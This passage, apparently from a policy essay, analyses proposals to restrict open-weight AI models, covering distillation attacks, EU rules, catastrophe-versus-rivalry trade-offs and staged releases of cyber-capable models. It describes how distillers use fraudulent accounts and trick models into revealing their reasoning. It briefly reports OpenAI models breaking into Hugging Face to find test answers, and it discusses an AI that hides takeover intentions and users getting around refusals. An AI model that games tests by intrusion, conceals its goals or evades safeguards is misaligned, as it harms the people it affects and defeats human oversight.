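Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, wasn't persuaded. The headline of his reply, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), goes on to accuse the company of wanting to outlaw whatever makes such models good. That is an exaggeration, though limits on chips and distillation would weaken Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing could also amount to a ban on releasing a very capable open model. If testers assume that users will remove its safeguards, the model may have no way to pass, while a closed model with the same abilities might. Such a ban would be justified if the danger were real. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply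 to Open Weight Models* accepts this kind of testing requirement but calls a general ban a terrible idea.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If the report is right, OpenAI's lobbying is hard to reconcile with its signature. Anthropic's might be consistent with its statement, which rejects a ban on open weights "as a category" but does not rule out measures against particular companies. Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on both companies' prices.

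The Times reported that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury and commerce secretaries had debated sanctions and trade bans for weeks, but that the administration backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected (The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*). The administration had preferred bans on specific models to a general ban. By 15 October, Zhou writes, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Chinese developers were still worried a month later. On 17 November, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported that a source at one of the leading Chinese laboratories had told Nikkei Asia that they feared a ban on their open-weight models.

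### Whether a ban would arm only criminals

Opponents often say that a ban would leave dangerous models only in the hands of criminals. This argument holds only if copies survive the ban, criminals keep using them after honest people stop, and honest people have nothing as good to use instead. If all three are true, the ban weakens defenders and leaves attackers as strong as before.

Copies of a popular model will certainly survive a ban, which is a good argument against banning the use of a model that is already public. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that stops a developer from publishing the next one, because that rule takes effect before criminals have the file.

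Skilled hackers and foreign intelligence services can run a banned model themselves, but a petty fraudster may depend on a website that hosts the model and does the technical work. Closing such sites would stop some criminals and make the crime more expensive for others. How much this would reduce crime depends on how many attackers rely on hosted services, which nobody in the dispute has measured publicly.

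The claim about defenders is the most important. In July 2026, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after commercial American ones had refused to help. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* notes that security researchers had already complained about the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Some closed developers give trusted defenders special access, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting it than those who study defence. A ban could exempt security work, as the House purchasing bill does, but a company under attack may not have time to check whether it qualifies.

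How much equal access helps defenders depends on the field. A defender with a good model can find and repair a hole in a program within days. In biology, Amodei argues, a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If so, giving everyone the model would help attackers far more than defenders. The argument about criminals is therefore fairly strong for software and weak for biological weapons, and in both cases it is stronger against a ban on use than against a limit on release.

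### How distillation gets around closed models

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities even if its developer keeps the weights secret. To distil a stronger model, a competitor sends it many questions in a field such as programming, then trains its own model to imitate the good answers. This is quicker than learning by trial and error, because each example already contains a solution. The most valuable examples include the reasoning that the stronger model writes before its answer, which shows how it divides up a problem or corrects a mistake.

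The practice is legal and common when a developer uses its own models or has permission. American companies object when competitors use false accounts to collect the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass for ordinary customers. If each answer ran to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $15, the collection would have cost $1.2 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

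Anthropic has since alleged, in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, that Alibaba carried out the largest known attack of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI company isnt advocating for ban*. In October Anthropic said Z.ai had taken cyber abilities from American models to build GLM-5.3. It also alleged that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had ended up at Claude, including one, linked to the Chinese army, about analysing surveillance video. Chan told Congress that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar distillation campaigns.

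The most detailed evidence concerns MiniMax, to which Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic identified the company from data attached to the requests and from the computers that sent them, and compared their timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models, but rarely in such a coordinated way. However, the records belong to Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them.

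The Chinese company Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China's commerce ministry has called the US government's accusations groundless. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that AI developers have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't settle whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

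Distillation probably explains only part of China's progress. Chan said it can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own. They may also have had better chips than the export controls allow. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, ending distillation would slow these companies less than their American rivals hope.

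Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claimed that new measures had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the measures. New customers can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation with the newest models, which makes it harder to trick a model into revealing its reasoning. Older models with weaker protection can't read newer models' reasoning. Two filters screen for extraction attempts, and Anthropic bans networks of linked accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. Since 24 September, it has also charged for some blocked requests.

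After a 90% cut, a distiller would need ten months to collect from Claude what used to take one. After a 99% cut, it would need more than eight years. But these are Anthropic's measurements of its own service, and a distiller can switch to another company's model. Zhou reports that Anthropic therefore asked other American providers to adopt similar defences. The defences can also block honest customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. It also says it has turned away a lot of revenue.

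If these defences slow Chinese developers, an equally capable open-weight model will appear later, so each month that an American company withholds its own model will prevent more harm. David Sacks has suggested that the defences might also make government action less urgent. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the new chip rule and American rivals.

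### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates open models according to their capability, regardless of country. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights and let anyone use, change and share the model.

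This relief doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could do that in under 12 days, so the threshold covers many models well below the frontier. Whether or not it publishes the weights, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

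The same duties apply to Chinese and American developers that offer their models in Europe. A developer could avoid them by excluding Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. The Commission can locate and fine that company far more easily than a laboratory in Beijing. But the Commission can't recall copies from people's machines, and a company that has only downloaded a model may be unable to do tests that require knowing how the developer trained it.

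Europe's approach doesn't require regulators to decide whether a heavily modified model is still Chinese. It also places obligations on American developers, unlike a ban on Chinese models. But it relies on developers wanting European customers, and a laboratory that only wants to publish its work and attract attention may not want any.

### Limiting release without Chinese agreement

Amodei concedes that testing before release has to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks the Chinese government might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

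Without an agreement, a limit on release works only until a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on how many such developers there are, as well as how fast they work. If three foreign laboratories could build the model, and each had an independent 50% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 87.5%, compared with 50% for a single laboratory. Controls that keep one Chinese company from catching up may therefore achieve very little if two others catch up anyway.

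The United States can also lengthen the delay by protecting closed models from theft and distillation and by limiting access to chips. It could join Europe and other large markets in requiring the same tests of any model that a cloud company hosts there. Chinese developers that wanted customers in those markets would then have a reason to test their models before publishing them, whatever the Chinese government thought. Developers could still publish a model that failed, but fewer people would have convenient access to it.

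Whether delaying a model's release by a few months is worthwhile depends on the danger. Software companies can repair many security holes in that time if someone reports them. Preparing vaccines and protective equipment for an engineered virus takes years, so a six-month limit on release would do little more than postpone the problem.

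## How optimism and pessimism about AI change the decision

Two officials can agree that a limit on AI would hold for six months and still disagree about whether to impose it, because one thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does. People often call the first a "doomer" and the second an "optimist". Each label runs together four beliefs that a person can hold separately:

- how likely people are to lose control of an AI system
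- how much harm criminals or terrorists could do with one
- how much good AI will do
- how bad it would be if a rival led

The same person can be optimistic about one effect of AI and pessimistic about another. Someone may expect AI to cure most diseases but also think it could kill everyone first. Someone else may dismiss the idea of an AI takeover but fear a Chinese lead. These beliefs support different policies. Fear of losing control is a reason to make developers more careful, while fear of misuse is a reason to limit who can get a model. Hope for the benefits is a reason to develop AI quickly, and fear of a rival is a reason to oppose any rule that slows only one side.

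### Weighing a catastrophe against the lead

Suppose a regulation would make a catastrophe less likely but would also make the United States more likely to lose its lead. It is worth having if

*p* × *C* > *q* × *L*,

where *p* is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be, *q* is the rise in the probability of losing the lead, and *L* is how bad that would be.

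If a regulation cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raises the chance of losing the lead to China from 20% to 30%, it is worth adopting when a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. If it instead cuts the risk from 1% to 0.8%, also a reduction of one fifth, and has the same effect on the lead, a catastrophe would have to be more than 50 times as bad. Two people can agree about how well the regulation works and how much it would help China, yet reach opposite conclusions because one started from a 10% risk and the other from 1%.

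People who agree on the risk can also disagree about the regulation. If both put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad as losing the lead should support the regulation, and someone who thinks it would be only twice as bad should oppose it. Few people would say human extinction is only twice as bad as losing the lead. But some people would also call a cyberattack that shuts down power grids for a week a catastrophe, and many would consider a lasting Chinese lead worse than that.

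This test treats the rival's AI as harmless. Suppose instead that either country's AI could cause the catastrophe if that country leads, and that a Chinese system would carry a 10% risk. The regulation then lowers the total risk only from 10% to 8.6%, because it also makes an unregulated Chinese system more likely to come first. For the regulation to be worthwhile, a catastrophe now has to be about seven times as bad as losing the lead. If a Chinese system would carry a 24% risk, the regulation doesn't reduce the total risk, and above 24% it makes a catastrophe more likely.

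Delay also means people wait longer for any benefits AI would bring. If that wait is 5% as bad as losing the lead, the figure of five in the first example rises to seven and a half.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing could also start a war, a risk the test ignores. Governments can count missiles but can't easily count or compare AI systems, so in a crisis both sides might expect to win. A regulation that made the race less intense would reduce that risk, while one that left the two countries evenly matched might increase it.

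### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the starting risk vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. It also cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster such as permanently losing control. In an older survey, experts put the chance of a "bad or extremely bad" outcome at 31%. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a 2022 survey with a median of about 10% for existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 1%.

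If the regulation always removes a fifth of the risk and makes losing the lead 10 percentage points more likely, these estimates produce very different answers.

| Starting risk | Who gives it | How much worse than losing the lead a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | LeCun, as an upper limit | 50 times |
| 5% | Typical median for extinction | 10 times |
| 10% | Median in the 2022 survey | 5 times |
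| 31% | Older survey, "bad or extremely bad" outcomes | 1.6 times |

The last row is less favourable to regulation than it looks, because a "bad" outcome can be much milder than extinction. A person who uses the 31% should therefore also use a lower cost. The surveys can't show which estimate is right. Most respondents are experts at building AI, which doesn't make them good at predicting an event that has never happened.

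### What well-known optimists and pessimists want

Marc Andreessen puts the danger of losing control near zero. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as writing that AI, like a toaster, "doesn't have goals" and "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". Andreessen (2023) describes AI as something people own and control "like any other technology". He thinks China uses AI to control its population, and he fears it will spread that use around the world. If there is almost no risk of catastrophe and a great deal to lose to a rival, no safety regulation would pass the test. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he would let companies build AI as aggressively as they can and let open-source AI spread without barriers.

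The comparison with a toaster is weak because a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal that its training or instructions gave it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. The break-in shows that people don't always control AI like any other technology, though it falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they consider doom almost certain if anybody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leading the race then has no value, because the winner dies with everyone else. Regulation in one country also has little value, because another country's system would be just as deadly. They therefore want a global ban on advanced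 AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Dario Amodei fears both a loss of control over AI and a Chinese lead. Someone with both fears will look for measures that reduce the risk of losing control without much increasing the chance of a Chinese lead, such as his combination of US safety rules and limits on China's access to chips.

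Even people who sign the same warning can want different policies. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. The three companies meanwhile continued to build more capable AI. Their chief executives may think that stopping would leave less careful developers in the lead. They also have far more money at stake than a professor does, and it's hard to know how much each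 reason counts.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Economists have tried to compare the harm of a catastrophe with the good that AI might do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. In his model, society can choose when to stop using AI.

In Jones' model, using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than *g*/*δ* times a person's annual consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. With his numbers, *g*/*δ* is 10. The usual estimates put a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 now, roughly six times the average consumption of $40,000, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so at some point society should stop using it.

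How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would be 55 times as rich if they survived, but the risk of extinction would be one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is only 5 and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but they show that a disagreement of one percentage point can change the best choice from using the AI for 40 years to not using it.

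He also considers an AI that poses all its risk on the first day. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for two possible benefits, with and without medical advances that double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
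| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because a very rich person gains little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose their value in the same way. An optimist about medicine therefore has more reason to accept risk than an optimist about economic growth. Poor people also have more reason to accept risk than rich people, since extra income benefits them more.

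Giving more weight to the future can strengthen either side. In Jones' calculations for the middle row with unlimited income, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The increase depends on counting the long lives of very many future people.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover, so they would accept less risk than the table allows. He also leaves out rivals and, as he acknowledges, the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

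### Learning about the danger before adopting AI

Acemoglu and Lensman study that kind of waiting. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. In one example, the initial probability that it is harmful is 20%, and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster. After 20 years without one, that probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. So it makes sense to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and in the others as the probability of harm falls. With the same 20% starting probability,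 full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, half of all industries cannot switch back, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output.

If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can favour slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful, and when output will be much larger later, a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefit. So someone with very high hopes for AI can have a reason to adopt it slowly, provided the possible damage grows along with its abilities. If the damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

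In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. A social media company, for instance, may profit from AI that spreads disinformation. A tax on each industry could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about each one. They could also keep AI out of the most dangerous industries for a set time and let the rest choose freely.

All this holds only if society learns about the danger whether or not it uses the technology. Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people learn about harms only by using AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, so that they find the problems sooner. (Gans is a different person from Gan, whose model of racing laboratories reached the opposite conclusion about speed.) According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential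 harms from artificial intelligence*, his point is that a pause helps only if people can learn about the harms during it.

Both arguments can be right about different harms. Companies probably can't learn how AI changes office work without using it in offices. But they can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone make a virus, and learning that from an actual outbreak would be much worse. Neither argument accounts for a rival that adopts AI while others study it.

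### Alexander's case for waiting until the first disaster

Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to open-weight models in his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He expects them to become dangerous and doubts that they can stay legal in the long run, but he doesn't want to campaign for a ban now. He argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, but after the first disaster they demand action and often go too far. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face incident. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence on prevention only when acting after the first disaster would be too late.

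Hacking doesn't meet that condition. If criminals use open-weight models to break into computers, they may do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses. Or defenders may stop the attacks with their own AI, in which case no ban is needed.

Biological terrorism worries him more, but he takes comfort in how bad most terrorists are at it. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero, and anthrax, ricin and botulinum are hard to use on a large scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. When someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax kills two instead, he expects the government to panic and ban everything.

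He makes an exception for an AI takeover because it would give no such warning. A system that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it could win with one sudden attack. He compares this to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, except that a superintelligence would not misjudge its chances. Preparing could also take years of research, so people have to start before they see the danger.

He also has a tactical reason not to campaign against open weights. The companies that support them are strong and sure they are right, so he thinks a campaign would use up all the goodwill that safety advocates have and still fail. He would rather safety advocates state their prediction honestly and then leave the matter to the government after the first disaster. He accepts that some people may die in the meantime, but he thinks the freedom that comes with owning an AI makes it worth giving supporters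 of open weights a chance to prove him wrong.

Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest objection. Biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so AI might go from making an attack twice as deadly to making it a thousand times as deadly before anyone attempts one. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings. If the deadliness doubled every four months, that would take three years. If terrorists made a serious attempt once every five years on average, there would be a 55% chance of no attempt in that time, and so no warning. If the deadliness doubled every month, the chance would be 86%.

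His reply is that AI will also make attempts more common, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough. With one attempt a year, the chance of no warning falls to 5% in the slower case but is still 47% in the faster one. These rates are invented, but they show that his reply is much stronger if AI improves slowly. His point about hacking is uncertain too, because after a wave of hacking a government may regulate software security but not biology.

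A ban after the first disaster may also come too late. If terrorists attack with an old model when much better ones are already free to download, a ban will stop the next release but leave the better models in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore depends on the warning coming while every published model is still fairly weak, and on the government being able to stop foreign releases as well as domestic ones.

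His exception for takeover is also open to dispute. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, Ord expects gradual progress to make the danger visible in existing systems, which he thinks could eventually lead the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack partly supports Ord, since it was a failure of control that everybody could see. But, as Alexander argues, a system too weak to hide its behaviour reveals little about what a stronger one would do.

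### What delay costs people alive today

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because without advanced AI everyone alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day.

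His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

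The calculation compares only launching now with never launching, so it isn't a recommendation to accept a 97% risk. People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. With Bostrom's death rates, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

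In many of his scenarios, developers should build the system quickly and then pause before using it widely. Researchers can learn more from the finished system than from weaker ones, so he expects rapid progress on safety in the first weeks or months and somewhat slower progress for about a year. The best pause in these scenarios often lasts between a few months and a few years. If safety tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should launch sooner when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing.

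A race makes this plan hard to follow, because the plan puts the pause at the moment when a rival has most to gain from continuing. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. The work may move to militaries or less careful countries. Chips may keep improving during the pause, so that AI jumps ahead when it ends. A government may also build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system afterwards.

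The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and less time to wait than someone who is young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would therefore mean launching earlier.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that at 58 he fears AI may kill him before he is 65. He calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent, and he sees the same fault in an essay by Amodei, who also wrote the September 2026 call for a slower pace. Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, predicts that people will quote it as a general case for speed even though it recommends no policy.

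The most important limit of Bostrom's analysis is his choice to leave out everyone not yet born. He argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction. Two people with the same estimate of the risk can therefore want launch dates decades apart because one counts only the living and the other also counts their possible descendants.

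### Why a state might choose to stop

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that no state would see stopping as in its own interest, because a rival could carry on and win. Roussel and colleagues tested this with a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, which would harm both states. Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, a state in this model can regard losing control as much worse than losing to its rival.

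The formulas give the point at which pausing becomes the better choice. Each number below is the harm from a loss of control divided by the benefit of a safe victory, for two states of equal ability.

| Situation | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
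| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning, little uncertainty | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same, so inspections or a treaty could lead both to pause. Uncertainty makes a pause more likely because a state that isn't sure it can win by racing has less reason to take the risk.

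The case is different when one state is far ahead. If its lead gives it a 95% chance of winning when both states act alike, it should pause even if the other races, because it will probably still win. The state behind should race unless losing control would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. If the United States were that far ahead, it could therefore pause, and the difficulty would be persuading China to pause too.

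The model's definition of "pause" weakens the result. If both states pause, they develop AI more slowly, but one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence and the advantage it brings. A real moratorium might delay those gains for decades, making it less attractive than it appears in the table. The model also lets each state choose only once. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call for a prohibition.

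A state's decision depends on how bad it believes losing control of AI would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes several governments then founded. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order, so the American record doesn't show a steady increase in concern.

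The public is more consistently worried. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause humanity's extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a University of Pennsylvania poll that Axios reported in May 2026, only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next decade.

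The wording makes some of these answers easy to give. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction and still think it very unlikely, and few people would say that a company should build something before it is safe. As reported, the pollsters didn't mention China in any of the four questions or ask what people would give up for more safety. Someone who wants developers to wait might change their mind if they heard that China would not wait, but these polls don't measure how many people would.

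## Arrangements meant to allow both sharing and restraint

Many people who want developers to be careful also want AI's benefits soon. Several proposals try to satisfy both wishes by sharing some things and withholding others. They differ in whom they bind, and in whether a company or country in a race has any reason to comply when it could gain by breaking them.

| Arrangement | What it shares | What it withholds | Whom it binds |
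|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A new model, with selected defenders | The same model, from everyone else for a time | The developer that chooses it |
| Shared safety methods | Ways to test and control models | Weights and most training methods | Nobody |
| Shared profits | Money | The technology | Companies that sign a contract |
| A limit on pace | Evidence that each party is keeping to it | Faster progress | Whoever agrees to it |
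| The US–China dialogue | Warnings and testing practices | Models and the best chips | Two governments, by political promise |

### Giving defenders a model first

People who find a security hole in software often tell its maker privately and wait 90 days before publishing the details, so that the maker can repair it. AI weakens this custom, because an attacker with a good model may find the same hole during those 90 days. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI developers can restore the defenders' head start by giving new models to defenders first.

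In one model, a developer decides how many weeks to give only defenders access to its new AI system. A defender and an attacker then race to fix or exploit the same security holes. The defender has to find a hole, then write, test and send out a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the hole and write a program that exploits it. The attacker can then strike every week, though the attacks do less damage as more users install the repair. The attacker can also study the repair to learn where the hole was.

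A better AI model raises each side's weekly chance of completing a step. A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With the rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

to find a hole and exploit it. A defender with the same model needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

to find the hole, write and test a repair, and spend a week sending it out. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, shows why the order of release matters.

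| Who has which model | Attacker can strike after | Defender sends out a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to everyone at once speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it doubles the attackers' head start from about a week and a half to three weeks. Withholding it from everyone leaves the head start at about a week and a half, and only giving defenders early access puts them ahead of attackers.

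These averages cover a single hole and leave out the attacker's option of studying the repair. Landolt and colleagues solve the full game with two holes. They count one week of attacks on a completely unrepaired hole as a loss of 1. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's total loss barely changes, from 13.8 to 13.2, and attacks become more frequent. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early cuts the loss by about 3.5, roughly a quarter.

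The result depends on success rates that nobody has measured directly. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who judged each model from its test results. Attackers also lose their head start at some rates, such as those for GPT-4o, where a defender would send out a repair after about 35 weeks and an attacker would need 39. When they varied the rates within the range over which the simulated experts disagreed, early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

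The length of the wait is much less certain. The best wait is 24 weeks when the software has two holes and 12 when it has one, but real software has thousands. The best length also depends on how much the developer loses by waiting, which Landolt and colleagues assumed to be 0.05 a week because they lacked public data. At that rate, the developer loses 1.2 over a 24-week wait, which prevents a loss of 3.5. If the developer loses more than about 0.145 a week, releasing the model to everyone immediately would be better than waiting 24 weeks, though a shorter wait might still be worthwhile.

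The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the race. Suppose Alder gives defenders an AI model 24 weeks before its public release, but Birch releases an equally capable one to the public after eight weeks. Attackers then switch to Birch's model, so Alder's remaining 16 weeks of restraint protect nobody, and Alder loses customers to Birch. A developer therefore has most reason to keep to a staged release when its lead over competitors is at least as long as the planned delay.

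### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to the best policy in the model. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations got all of Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 security holes in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as were found with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. Two months is about a third of the 24 weeks in their main calculation. They treat all defenders as one party, but software makers outside the programme had no early access and faced better-equipped attackers as soon as the public got Fable 5.

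OpenAI controlled access to GPT-6 Astra mainly by limiting who could use certain abilities. According to its September 2026 launch announcement, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would give the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

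A company in a race gives up less with this approach, because it can sell the model to the public almost immediately. The approach can also keep the restricted abilities from attackers for much longer than two months. But the protection depends on the safeguards. Anyone with an Astra subscription can try to get around its refusals, which attackers without access to Mythos Preview couldn't do, and one successful method can spread quickly. Both companies chose these limits themselves and could drop them if a rival released something similar without any.

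### Sharing safety methods

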